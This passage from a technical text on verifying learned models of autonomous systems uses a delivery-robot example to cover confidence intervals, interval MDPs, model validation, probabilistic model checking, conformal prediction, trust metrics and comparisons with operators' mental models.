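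### Intervals for the robot's success rates

Conformance testing compares outputs one by one, which doesn't work for a probability, because a single failed crossing is compatible with a success rate of 99% or 80%. The usual approach is to report an interval around each estimated rate. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, over repeated logs, captures the true rate at least 95% of the time.

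Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple interval whose half-width after *n* observations is √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)), with δ = 0.05 for 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson interval takes more calculation. Its lower end is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the one observed would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper end is the rate at which a result at least as bad would have that probability.

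| View | Successful crossings | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 990 of 1,000 | 0.99 ± 0.043 | 0.982 to 0.995 |
| Blocked | 80 of 100 | 0.80 ± 0.136 | 0.708 to 0.873 |

Hoeffding's interval is wider because the inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1 and doesn't use the fact that results vary little when the rate is close to 100%. If the operator requires 95%, the lower end of the interval for clear views is just below that with Hoeffding (94.7%) but well above it with Clopper–Pearson.

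Halving the width of the intervals takes four times as many crossings. Both methods require the crossings to be independent. If the 100 blocked crossings all took place in one week beside the same parked van, they are weaker evidence about blocked junctions in general than the table suggests.

A larger problem is that these intervals measure only the uncertainty from limited data. In the earlier example, where the learning algorithm merged two sorts of junction, the model has a single success rate of 97%, from 1,070 successes in 1,100 crossings. Its Clopper–Pearson interval runs from roughly 96% to 98%, but the true rates could well be 99% and 80%, both outside the interval. The merged model looks more certain than the correct one because it pools more data.

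### Models that carry their uncertainty

A Markov decision process (MDP) normally has one probability for each transition. An *interval MDP* has a range of probabilities instead, and anyone who uses it must allow for every value in the range. The usual way to choose an action is to assume the worst case each time and pick the action that does best under it.

Accounting for uncertainty in the estimates can change which route a robot should choose. Suppose the robot can avoid the familiar blocked junction by taking a new route, where 9 of 10 crossings have gone well. The new route has the higher estimated success rate, at 90% against 80%, but its Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 55.5% to 99.7%. The lower end of the interval is 70.8% for the familiar junction and 55.5% for the new route, so a cautious planner would stay with the familiar junction until it had more data.

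In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Marnix Suilen, Thiago Simão, David Parker and Nils Jansen learn interval MDPs while data is still coming in. "Anytime" means the learner can stop at any point and still have a usable model and policy. Suilen told the Dagstuhl seminar that intervals can come with or without a PAC guarantee (summary published by Enkel and colleagues). The version without the guarantee, *linearly updating intervals*, is faster and needs less data, and he reports that its policies perform about as well.

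In a simplified form, this second version counts the starting interval as a fixed number of observations. Suppose the robot starts with the interval from 0 to 1, which counts as 10 observations, and then succeeds at 80 of 100 blocked crossings. The new lower end treats the 10 imaginary crossings as failures, giving 80/110, or 73%. The new upper end treats them as successes, giving 90/110, or 82%. This interval is narrower than Clopper–Pearson's, but it has no 95% guarantee, because the 10 was a choice. That may be fine for picking a route, but for a claim about trustworthiness it is worth collecting the extra data to get the guarantee.

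Neil Walkinshaw and Robert Hierons proposed another approach in *Modelling Second-Order Uncertainty in State Machines* (2023). Second-order uncertainty is uncertainty about a probability itself. Walkinshaw explained to the seminar that data always supports some parts of an inferred model better than others, and that the model should record this. Their state machines use Subjective Logic, which replaces a probability with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the usual formulas are

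belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

For clear views this gives the robot a belief of 0.988 and an uncertainty of 0.002, and for blocked views 0.784 and 0.020. The approach is most useful for transitions with almost no data. For example, the transition missing from the passively learned model, for a "person" reading during the wait, would have an uncertainty of 1, so an engineer could see where to test next. Walkinshaw says his inference method can run on top of any conventional algorithm for learning state machines. But it inherits that algorithm's mistakes about which states to merge, so the merged junction would have an uncertainty of only 0.002.

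### Checking a model for its intended use

A learned model needs to be checked on data that was not used to build it. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, which gives guidance on assuring robots and autonomous systems, requires this, along with evidence from every defined operating scenario. For the robot, setting aside a random tenth of the log gives about 100 crossings with a clear view but only 10 with a blocked view, which is too few to distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 90%.

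Some researchers check a model against the same data it learned from. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes simulated drivers that each infer one human driver's goal from a recording. The researchers put each simulated driver in the recorded situation and compared its behaviour with the human's. They argue that this check is fair because the simulated driver pursues the inferred goal fully and may therefore behave differently from the human. They also call it a best-case scenario. A model that fails this check is certainly flawed, but passing it is little evidence that the model will be right in new situations.

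Even a separate test set may cover the wrong inputs. In *Context-Specific Validation of Data-Driven Models*, Bansal, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) consider engineers who learn a model of a physical system and use it to design a controller. The standard check feeds the same inputs to the model and the system and finds the largest difference between their paths. Bansal and colleagues object that most of those inputs may never occur in the controller's task. A crude model can therefore be good enough for the task but fail the standard check because of errors on inputs the task doesn't involve.

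Their method, CuSTOM, therefore checks the model in use. For each task in a given set, it uses the model to design a controller, runs that controller on both the model and the system, and measures how much the results differ in the respect that matters for the task. The model is valid for those tasks if the largest difference stays below a threshold. In their running example, the system is a pendulum that the controller must bring to rest at a chosen angle, and the model is a simple linear approximation. The comparison considers only where the pendulum ends up.

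Finding the largest difference is hard because every trial on the real system takes time. Picking tasks at random gives a guarantee much like the PAC one. After about 300 random tasks, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of tasks have a difference larger than the worst one seen. But this puts no limit on how much larger it might be, as Bansal and colleagues point out, so a model can pass hundreds of random checks and still be disastrously wrong on the remaining 1%.

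CuSTOM searches for bad cases. After each trial, it fits a statistical model that predicts the difference for untried tasks and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tries the task for which the predicted difference plus an allowance for uncertainty is highest. This takes fewer trials than random sampling. Bansal and colleagues also derive a probabilistic upper limit on the largest difference. The limit depends on assumptions about how the difference varies across tasks, typically that similar tasks give similar differences. That assumption could fail for the robot, because moving a van by half a metre can block a clear view.

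Lawyers have begun to ask for the same kind of check. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) argues that anyone who deploys an AI system trained and tested in a learned simulation must first establish that the simulation is valid for its intended use, because an error in it can spread to every system trained in it and every certification based on it.

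### A learned controller outside its training conditions

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) shows how much the choice of test conditions can matter. It tests a learned controller rather than a behavioural model of one, but the lesson about validation applies to both. The controller, G-Maneuver, performs a J-turn, in which a car reversing at speed spins 180° and drives off forwards. Earlier work had reported success in 90.11% of runs, all on dry asphalt and from a single starting state.

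The new tests covered 1,152 combinations of conditions in CARLA, a driving simulator. The researchers varied the weather, the pause before the manoeuvre began, and two thresholds that set when the controller moves from one phase of the turn to the next. They also varied two settings that shouldn't matter, including the time of day, and these made almost no difference. A run counted as complete if the car turned between 170° and 190°. For the run to be accepted, the car also had to have stopped spinning and sliding when the controller handed back control.

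Only 215 runs (18.7%) were complete, and 195 (16.9%) were acceptable. In more than half of all runs, the car turned too little. No run succeeded when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator had placed the car on the road, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. In fog, 4.9% of runs were acceptable, compared with 20.1% in clear weather. However, the car was already rolling at the start of the fog runs, so the fog may not be the cause of the difference.

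The 16.9% is an average over a grid in which every combination counts equally, however often it would occur in use, so it is not the controller's success rate on the road. The two thresholds are part of the controller's schedule, and six of their twelve combinations never produced an acceptable run. With the best combination, 54 of 96 runs were acceptable. All 24 runs that began after only half a second failed, so this setting succeeded in 54 of the other 72, or 75%. The study still shows that the original 90% was a poor guide to performance from other starting states, and that testing under the original conditions could not have revealed this.

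The results also depended on how success was defined. The test software's built-in score was looser, accepting any turn within 25° of 180° and counting rotation after the controller had handed back control. By that score, the best threshold combination succeeded 54.2% of the time. Under the stricter test, the same combination never succeeded, because the controller ended the turn too early and the car then coasted round.

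Chandra Shekar and colleagues also checked the simulator, which is itself a model. In two low-speed J-turns, a real car turned by 179.3° and 170.7°, close to the simulated average of 181.6°. But the simulated car's sideways acceleration was between 3.5 and 11 times the real car's, and its body rolled only about a tenth as far. Engineers could use this simulator to study whether the car completes its turn, at least at low speed, but not whether it might roll over. There were only two real runs, both under conditions where the simulation had predicted success.

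### Systems that change after learning

When a system changes, for example through a software update, an accurate model of it can become wrong and its intervals misleading. Suppose that after the 100 blocked crossings in the log, a worn sensor lowers the robot's success rate to 60%, and 60 of the next 100 blocked crossings succeed. The pooled rate is 70%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 63% to 76%. This interval is narrower than the one from the first 100 crossings, but it excludes the robot's current rate. Suilen says that linearly updating intervals have the advantage of adapting easily when new data contradicts the old.

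Engineers can watch for signs of change instead of discarding old data by guesswork. *Behavior-based model construction* suggests using learned models to monitor the running system. Engineers compare what the system does with what the model predicts, and investigate any discrepancy. Suppose an update makes the robot move on the second clear reading after a pedestrian, instead of the third. The first time this happens, the monitor records the readings person, clear, clear and the answers stop, stop, go. The model predicted a third "stop", so this sequence is a counterexample. L* can use it to learn the new controller, which has only two states.

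Bernhard Steffen and Falk Howar presented a system for doing this continuously at the Dagstuhl seminar. Enkel and colleagues describe this "lifelong learning" framework as combining automata learning, monitoring and automatic requirement checking in a six-phase cycle meant to cover a system's whole life. It uses ALEX, an open-source web tool in which engineers define test blocks and learn Mealy machines. The framework improves the customer's original test suite over time, and after an update it draws a diagram of how the old and new behaviour differ. For the robot, the diagram would show that the second clear reading after a pedestrian now produces "go", and someone would still have to decide whether that is an improvement or a fault.

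Steffen and Howar say their framework guarantees that quality can only increase. This is plausible if quality means performance on an accumulating set of tests, but the guarantee can't cover behaviour that neither the tests nor the monitoring has reached. They demonstrated it on an adaptive cruise control system that students built in a one-year project. *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025) shows how to assemble a lifelong learning process with monitoring from LearnLib, an open-source Java library.

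Monitoring quickly detects a sudden change in a deterministic controller, because a single wrong output is enough to reveal it. A falling success rate takes much longer to detect. Only one in ten of the robot's crossings has a blocked view, the scenario that matters most, so collecting 100 new observations of it takes about 1,000 crossings.

Some errors produce no discrepancy. Rushby recommends that autonomous vehicles constantly predict what their sensors will report and treat large prediction errors as a warning, but he gives an example where this fails. If a car's perception system cannot detect red cars, its model of the road contains none. The car therefore predicts none and perceives none, so there is no prediction error until it hits one. The delivery robot has a similar weakness when a van hides someone, because its controller then outputs "go", as the model of the controller predicts.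 Rushby's remedy is a second perception system that has a different design and training data, or one that looks specifically for hazards. A fixed camera above the junction could serve as the robot's second system, since it would record the people the robot's own sensor misses.

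## Computing trustworthiness from a learned model

Engineers who have checked a learned model can use it to calculate how likely the system is to satisfy a requirement. An example requirement for the delivery robot is that it enters no one's safety zone during a shift. A shift has the everyday mix of ten crossings, nine with a clear view and one with a blocked view.

### From a requirement to a probability

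A program can only check a requirement that someone has written in a formal language. Temporal logic is a family of such languages for describing how events unfold over time. Two of its basic operators are G ("always") and F ("at some point"). If *zone* means that the robot is inside someone's safety zone, the requirement is

G ¬zone,

where ¬ means "not". Probabilistic versions of the logic add a probability to the formula. P≥0.95 [G ¬zone] means that at least 95% of shifts must pass without an entry, and P=? [G ¬zone] is a request for the probability itself.

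Probabilistic model checking computes this probability exactly for a given model. The robot satisfies the formula if it never reaches a bad state, so the model checker can compute the chance of reaching one and subtract it from 1. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) sets out this *reachability* problem for Markov decision processes (MDPs).

The program works backwards from the end of the shift. Suppose the blocked crossing comes last. Just before it, the chance of finishing without an entry is 0.80. One crossing earlier it is 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792, and one before that it is 0.99 × 0.792 = 0.784. After nine such steps the program reaches the start of the shift, where the result is

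0.99⁹ × 0.80 = 0.73.

The order of the crossings makes no difference. A robot that succeeds at 97% of its crossings enters someone's safety zone in about 27% of its shifts. Over 20 shifts, its chance of never entering one is about 0.2%. A trustworthiness figure therefore needs a stated period. An operator who wants 95% of shifts to be free of entries needs a robot that succeeds at about 99.5% of crossings.

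Many models contain loops, so the program has no last step to start from. Suppose a shift ends with probability 0.1 after each crossing, which makes ten crossings on average, and each crossing succeeds with the everyday average probability of 0.971. The probability *x* of a shift without an entry then satisfies

x = 0.971 × (0.1 + 0.9x),

because the robot has to succeed once, and then either the shift ends or the robot is back where it started. The solution is x = 0.77. A larger model has one such equation per state, and the program solves them together.

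An MDP can also include choices without specifying how they are made. Suppose some other software decides whether the robot uses the blocked junction or the new route from the earlier example, where 9 of 10 crossings went well. The program computes the lowest and highest values, which are 0.73 if the software always picks the junction and 0.82 if it always picks the new route. The lower figure is the sensible one to report for a safety requirement, unless the engineers know how the software chooses.

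These calculations assume that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. That would be false if the robot's failures clustered on days when its sensor was dirty. More than 73% of shifts would then be free of entries, but the bad shifts would tend to have several. Engineers could include the sensor's condition in the model's state if the log records it.

### The range around the result

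The rates of 0.99 and 0.80 are estimates from limited data. If engineers replace them with the Clopper–Pearson intervals from the previous section, the program can compute the lowest and highest results that the intervals allow.

| Rates that vary | Lowest | Highest | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| blocked view only | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| clear view only | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.09 |

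Each interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so the chance that at least one misses is at most 10%. The range from 0.60 to 0.84 therefore has a joint confidence of at least 90%. For 95% joint confidence, each interval would need about 97.5% confidence and would be a little wider.

The 100 blocked-view records account for most of the width, even though only one crossing in the shift has a blocked view. Adding 300 more of them at the same success rate would narrow the range to about 0.64 to 0.80, while adding 3,000 more clear-view records would narrow it only to about 0.63 to 0.82. In everyday use, it takes 3,000 crossings to collect 300 with a blocked view. Engineers can get a better figure sooner by deliberately sending the robot past parked vans, with someone ready to stop it.

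### Counting runs instead

Statistical model checking estimates the probability from observed or simulated runs. In the simplest form, engineers run the system many times, check each run against the formula, and compute a confidence interval from the share of runs that satisfy it. If 73 of 100 shifts are free of entries, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.63 to 0.81.

This range is narrower than the model's and has higher confidence, although 100 shifts contain slightly fewer crossings than the log. The model's range is wider because it allows for both rates being at their worst, or both at their best, at once. But the model covers shifts that nobody has run. For a shift with two blocked crossings, it gives 0.99⁸ × 0.80² = 0.59, whereas counting would require a new set of shifts.

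Algorithms can also combine the two approaches by sampling the system, estimating each transition, solving the resulting interval model, and collecting more samples if the range is too wide. On a large model, they have to divide the permitted chance of error among all the transitions. With 1,000 transitions and a total of 5%, each gets 0.005%, which would widen Hoeffding's interval for the robot's blocked crossings from ±0.14 to ±0.23.

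Meggendorfer and colleagues show that many of these samples are unnecessary. An algorithm can use Clopper–Pearson intervals instead of Hoeffding's, and it can ignore transitions whose exact probabilities don't affect the answer. If an action has only two possible outcomes, estimating one's probability also gives the other's. In their experiments, such improvements reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

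Counting assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future use. The combined method also assumes that the next step depends only on the current state and action, and it requires engineers to know which transitions are possible. If they don't, they have to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition, so that they can tell when they have probably seen every outcome.

Ordinary confidence intervals are also valid only if the decision to stop collecting data doesn't depend on the results. An engineer who recalculates the interval after every shift, and stops as soon as it clears her threshold, will be wrong more often than the stated 5%. *Confidence sequences*, an idea from the 1960s, are intervals that remain valid however often she recalculates. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies them to MDPs.

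### Safety margins and surrogate models

Signal temporal logic, which describes continuous measurements, can give each run a *robustness value* as well as a pass or fail result. This value is the margin by which the run satisfies or violates a formula. It distinguishes a robot that clears a pedestrian's safety zone by 5 centimetres from one that clears it by a metre, although both pass.

Suppose the safety zone extends 1 metre from each person. The robot must always stay more than 1 metre away, and its margin at any moment is its distance from the nearest person minus 1 metre. Because the requirement must always hold, the robustness value is the smallest margin in the run. For a requirement that only has to hold at some point, it would be the largest. If the robot's distances during a crossing are 3.0, 1.6, 1.3 and 2.2 metres, the robustness value is 0.3 metres. If the closest distance is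 0.9 metres, the value is −0.1 metres and the robot has violated the requirement.

Margins can reveal deterioration before any failures occur, but the measurements have to be accurate and frequent. A robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second and records its distance every half second travels 0.75 metres between readings, so the log may miss the closest approach. Combining two requirements with "and" takes the smaller of their margins, so if one is in seconds and the other in metres, someone has to decide how many seconds of delay are equivalent to a metre of distance. A robustness value also describes only one run, so engineers need many runs or a model to find out how often the margin is negative.

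Running a physical system many times is slow, so engineers often use a *surrogate model*, a fast substitute learned from data. Jyotirmoy Deshmukh told the Dagstuhl seminar that he and his colleagues verify requirements written in signal temporal logic on neural surrogates, then convert the results into probabilistic guarantees for the original system. Enkel and colleagues summarise his talk and one by Nicola Paoletti on *conformal prediction*, which can be used to convert results in this way.

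Conformal prediction measures how wrong the surrogate has been and allows for that much error in future. For the robot, it could work as follows:

1. Engineers record 99 real crossings and use the surrogate to predict the margin at each.
2. For each crossing they subtract the real margin from the predicted one, which shows how far the prediction was too optimistic.
3. They sort these errors and take the 95th smallest. Say it is 0.2 metres.
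4. They subtract 0.2 metres from every new prediction. A predicted margin of 0.5 metres becomes a lower limit of 0.3 metres.

At a new crossing, the real margin will be at or above its limit with at least 95% probability. In general, with *n* errors and a permitted failure rate of α, engineers take the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the surrogate is poor, but the limits are then too low to be useful.

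The technique, which Paoletti describes as assumption-free, makes no assumptions about the surrogate or the shape of the error distribution. The standard version does assume that the new crossing comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, so the guarantee can fail if the engineers recorded the crossings in summer and the robot now works in snow. Deshmukh presents the conversion to the real system as a way to address such shifts, but it requires some knowledge of how much conditions have changed.

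The 95% is also an average over all crossings. The limits could hold at 99% of clear-view crossings but only 59% of blocked ones and still average 95%. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating each scenario separately, which takes at least 19 crossings per scenario for a 95% guarantee.

### A learned cruise controller

Some requirements allow no exceptions, so engineers check whether a violation is possible at all. Lin and colleagues did this in 2019 for the cruise controller learned from human driving. The controller is a *hybrid automaton*, a state machine that also contains equations for continuous motion. To build it, they sorted recorded speeds and distances into ten symbols, learned a state machine from sequences of those symbols, and fitted an acceleration equation to each group of states. The recordings didn't cover every situation, so the program that translated the controller for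 verification added missing transitions, all leading back to the starting state.

A program called SpaceEx then computed a set that contains every position and speed the two cars could reach. The car in front could brake or hold its speed freely, within limits. If the set contains no collision, none is possible in the model. If the set does contain a collision, it may not be possible, because the set can include positions and speeds that the cars can't actually reach.

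The learned controller failed this check until the researchers added the safety state, which makes the car brake fully whenever it gets too close, for example within two seconds of the car in front. The recordings contained no collisions or near misses, so the controller had not learned to brake in an emergency. The researchers calculated that one version would brake at less than half the car's capacity in the worst case.

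SpaceEx also proved that a car with the same safety state was safe even when it otherwise accelerated and braked at random. So the proof depends on the safety state and is not evidence that the controller learned anything about safety from people. Learning from people made its driving more human. With the safety state, its simulated trajectories were closer to those of real drivers than a standard controller's or a neural network's.

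The proof also has narrow assumptions. The cars start 150 metres apart, and the car in front never drops below 22 metres per second on the highway or 3 in town, so the proof does not cover a stationary queue. The model also leaves out reaction delays, because SpaceEx could not track a long history.

### Incomplete requirements

Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, lists three obstacles to guarantees for complex autonomous systems. Engineers have to turn high-level goals into verifiable requirements, build faithful models, and treat machine-learned components as black boxes. Model learning helps with black boxes, and validation shows how faithful a model is, but neither supplies the requirements.

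A robot that never moves satisfies the robot's requirement perfectly, so it needs a second requirement, such as F delivered, with a time limit. Abeywickrama et al. describe the same conflict between safety and progress for a driverless car in a crowded market square. The safest course is to wait until the way is completely clear, but a car that creeps forward is more likely to get through.

The formula is also too strict. If a pedestrian walks up to the robot while it is stationary, the distance falls below 1 metre, which counts as a violation. People would understand without being told that the robot is not at fault. Abeywickrama et al. give a similar example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. A program that tries to construct a controller for this robot may report that none exists, because the specification omits the fact that walls don't move.

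Rules written for people are harder still to formalise. Under the UK Highway Code, drivers who have overtaken should move back to the left as soon as they can, without cutting in. They should also not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down, but whether that happens depends partly on the other driver. Two engineers could turn these rules into different formulas and compute different probabilities from the same model, and the precision of those probabilities would not show which formula is right.

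### Scenario weights

The 73% also depends on the mix of crossings. On a campus with building work, where all ten crossings in a shift have a blocked view, it falls to 0.80¹⁰, or 11%. The merged model from the earlier example has only one type of junction, so it gives 76% for both kinds of shift. That is 3 percentage points too high for the everyday mix and 65 points too high for the campus with building work.

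An operator can also raise a robot's average success rate without improving the robot. If she changes its routes so that 99% of crossings have a clear view, the average rises from 97.1% to 98.8%, although the robot still fails at one in five blocked crossings. The new routes do protect pedestrians, because the robot meets fewer dangerous junctions, but it copes no better with parked vans. Engineers should therefore report a figure for each scenario alongside any average, and state the mix of scenarios used to calculate it.

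### Rare harms

Zone entries are common enough to count, but injuries should be rare. A model learned by counting assigns zero probability to any event missing from the log. If the log contains no injuries, a program that uses this model will report that injuries are impossible.

An interval avoids this mistake. By the same calculation as for random tests, after *n* crossings without an injury, engineers can be 95% confident that the probability of an injury per crossing is below about 3/*n*. For 1,100 crossings, that upper bound is about one in 370. Lowering it to one in a million would require 3 million crossings without an injury, which would take a fleet of 100 robots, each working one shift a day, more than eight years.

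Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. By the same method, a single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. After a major software update, the earlier miles may no longer count.

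A model can reduce the need for data by dividing a rare harm into steps, such as zone entry, then contact, then injury. The robot's log contains 30 zone entries, enough for a rough estimate of the first step. But to show that fewer than one entry in 1,000 leads to an injury, engineers would need about 3,000 entries without one, and they should not collect those on a real campus. They would probably use a simulator instead, and the result would then depend on how accurate the simulator is in the situations with the least real data.

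### One score or a profile

Users care about qualities other than safety, and some of these can go into the same formula. For example, a model that includes deliveries and camera footage could give the probability that in one shift the robot enters no one's safety zone, delivers every parcel on time and uploads no footage. This number has a clear meaning and needs no weights, but a late parcel counts as much as an injury.

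Fairness is harder to include because it involves comparing groups. Liebherr et al. list several measures, including the difference between two groups' rates of good outcomes. If 98% of crossings go well when the person at the junction is walking and 91% when she uses a wheelchair, the difference is 7 percentage points. Engineers could compute this from a learned model if the log records who was there, but the result is a difference between two probabilities rather than the probability of a good outcome. Abeywickrama et al. add that some definitions of fairness conflict, so no system can satisfy them all. For instance, the robot might make crossings as safe for wheelchair users as for people walking by waiting longer for them, but then it would block their path for longer.

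Privacy is also measured in its own units. In differential privacy, the parameter ε limits how much an attacker can learn about whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Accountability depends on documentation, audits and people who answer for mistakes, none of which appear in a model of the robot's behaviour. To combine privacy and accountability with a safety figure, someone has to invent a common scale and choose weights.

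There is still a case for a single score. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, reviewed more than 60 papers and standards and grouped the qualities they found into eight categories. They suggest that a purchasing manager or member of the public may need something simpler, such as a star rating. Comparing two systems on eight qualities also seldom shows which is better. If the qualities varied independently, one system would be at least as good as the other on all eight in only one pair out of 128.

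In *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025) use this strict kind of ranking to decide which vehicle's view of a pedestrian to believe. A vehicle ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. If one vehicle is closer to the pedestrian and the other has a better angle, neither ranks above the other.

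A weighted score removes such ties, but the ranking then depends on the weights. Suppose robot A has 73% of shifts free of zone entries and 95% of deliveries on time, while robot B has 80% and 85%. With equal weights, A wins by 84 to 82.5. If safety counts for four-fifths of the score, B wins by 81 to 77.4, although neither robot's behaviour has changed. Punctuality can also make up for zone entries in a weighted score, which few pedestrians would accept.

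Chance and colleagues propose a star rating that rises with the number of independent methods, such as formal proof and testing, that support the claim that a system meets its standards. Lower-risk applications need less evidence for the same rating. Two systems with equal stars can therefore behave very differently. The rating might help a buyer, but it does not provide a probability to compare with what a user expects.

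For experts, Chance and colleagues propose a chart that shows each quality against the minimum level it must reach. In their fictitious example, a swarm of robots meets most of its minimums but has too many idle robots. The chart shows this problem, which an average could hide. Reporting each quality separately also seems the better default for calibration, because a user's belief about blocked junctions can only match a figure for blocked junctions. It does not prevent manipulation, however. Liebherr and colleagues report that optimising for a particular fairness metric can make a system less fair, and that powerful organisations may choose whichever metric suits them. The users, or someone acting for them, should therefore choose the measures and minimum levels before anyone computes the results.

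## People's mental models and how to compare them with the system

The operator in the running example expects 88% of blocked-view crossings to go well, although the estimate from the log is 80%. Her expectation depends on what she thinks the robot can see and how she thinks it decides. To find out why her figure is wrong, engineers need to know her mental model and where it differs from how the robot works.

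### Finding out what people believe

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry small-scale models of the world in their heads and use them to try out actions before taking them. These models can be wrong for years without causing trouble. Willett Kempton described in 1986 how some people think of a thermostat as a valve, like a tap, and turn it up high to heat a room faster. An ordinary on/off heating system doesn't heat the room any faster this way, but the room does get warm, so they have no reason to change their minds.

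Researchers cannot access an operator's mental model directly, as Rushby (2002) points out in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*. They have to infer it from what people say and do, and every method of doing so has weaknesses.

In a *prediction task*, researchers describe a situation and ask a person what the system will do next. The answers are easy to compare with a state machine. The W-method shows that nine test sequences are enough to tell whether a machine with at most three states matches the delivery robot's controller, so nine questions might be enough to test a person's mental model. But someone who understands the robot perfectly and slips on 5% of questions has a 37% chance of getting at least one of the nine wrong. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces this to about 6%, if the slips are independent.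 However, 27 questions about clear readings may also teach the person that clear readings matter.

In a *think-aloud* study, people say what they are thinking while they use the system. This shows their reasoning as it happens, but experienced users do many things without putting them into words, and talking can change how they do the task.

In *teach-back*, a person explains the system to someone else. The explanation can show how they connect the parts, but someone with a good model may explain it badly, and people may invent details to fill gaps. Explaining also changes what people think they know. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002 that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain how the devices worked.

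*Questionnaires* are quick, but they often measure confidence instead of knowledge. In *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) asked people how strongly they agreed that they could predict a robot's future performance, and someone who was confident in a mistaken model of the robot would also agree.

Researchers can also take a model from the training manual, but this generic model may differ from what any individual user believes.

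### Automation surprise and mode confusion

An *automation surprise* occurs when a system behaves differently from what its operator's mental model predicts. *Mode confusion* is a common cause. Many systems have modes in which the same input has different effects, and an operator who is mistaken about the current mode will make wrong predictions even if she understands each mode perfectly.

Rushby analyses a case that Everett Palmer reported from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour simulator missions. One crew was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that altitude and armed altitude capture, the setting that makes the autopilot stop climbing there. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched itself to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, which disarmed the capture setting. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which took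 the autopilot out of its levelling-off mode. Because capture was already disarmed, the autopilot was no longer set to stop the climb at 5,000 feet.

As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. Altitude capture had armed, but the autopilot had then disarmed it. The only sign of this vulnerable condition was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from a small display window.

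### Running two models in parallel

If engineers write a person's mental model as a state machine, a program can give it and the learned model the same inputs and check whether their outputs differ. Conformance testing compares a model with a real system in the same way.

Suppose two people on the campus have different beliefs about the delivery robot. Ana thinks it moves off at the first clear reading after a pedestrian. Ben thinks it stays stopped until someone releases it. Both know that it stops for people. Their expectations for one encounter are as follows:

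| Reading | Robot | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | stop | stop | stop |
| clear | stop | **go** | stop |
| clear | stop | **go** | stop |
| clear | go | go | **stop** |

To find such differences without knowing where to look, the program keeps track of pairs of states, one from each machine. It starts with both machines in their starting states, tries every reading, notes which new pairs it reaches, and repeats this from each new pair. If it explores shorter sequences first, the first sequence it finds that reveals a difference is as short as possible. That sequence is "person, clear" for Ana and "person, clear, clear, clear" for Ben.

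The search is exhaustive because there are few pairs of states. Ben's machine has two states, "moving" and "stopped", and the robot's has three. Only four of the six possible pairs can occur, so eight checks cover every sequence of readings, however long.

The comparison is only as accurate as the learned model. Ben's machine is identical to the first hypothesis that L* produced for this robot. If the engineers had accepted that hypothesis without testing it, the program would have found no difference between it and Ben's belief, and they would have concluded that he understood the robot.

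The comparison also assumes that Ana and Ben know what the sensor reports, but they just see a robot standing still and cannot tell whether it has had one clear reading or two. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) call this kind of problem an interface ambiguity, where the system does not effectively communicate its internal state to its driver. They found 52 transitions that violated at least one of the properties they used to check for such ambiguities.

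### Why counting disagreements is misleading

In the encounter above, Ana is wrong twice and Ben once. The gap is similar over a long run. Suppose one reading in ten is "person", independently of the others, and that Ben concludes someone released the robot whenever he sees it move off. Ana is then wrong at 17% of readings and Ben at 7%. By this measure, Ben understands the robot much better.

But Ana's mistakes usually delay her by only a few seconds, whereas Ben may crouch beside a wheel to pick something up because he believes the robot can't move. If he is below the sensor's field of view, the readings stay clear and the robot drives off. Suppose this happens in one encounter out of 200. Over 1,000 encounters, Ana makes 2,000 wrong predictions and Ben makes 1,000, but five of Ben's could injure him.

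A measure of risk therefore has to weight each disagreement by how often it occurs, how likely the person is to act on the mistaken expectation, and how much harm could result. Weighting unexpected movement more heavily than unexpected stopping is not enough, because a cyclist who shares Ana's belief and follows the robot closely could run into it when it stays put. The same wrong prediction is harmless for a pedestrian, but the state machines don't show this difference because neither includes what people do near the robot.

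The two errors also differ in how soon people discover them. In a 2022 talk about perception, Rushby describes a theory in which small prediction errors refine a person's model and a large one, a surprise, makes the person reconsider it, and he adds that mental models work in a similar way. Ana will be surprised in her first encounter, but Ben may always walk away before the third clear reading and so not discover his error until it matters.

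The parallel comparison also misses dangers that involve no disagreement, such as a pedestrian whom a van hides from the sensor.

### Checking an autopilot against a pilot's expectations

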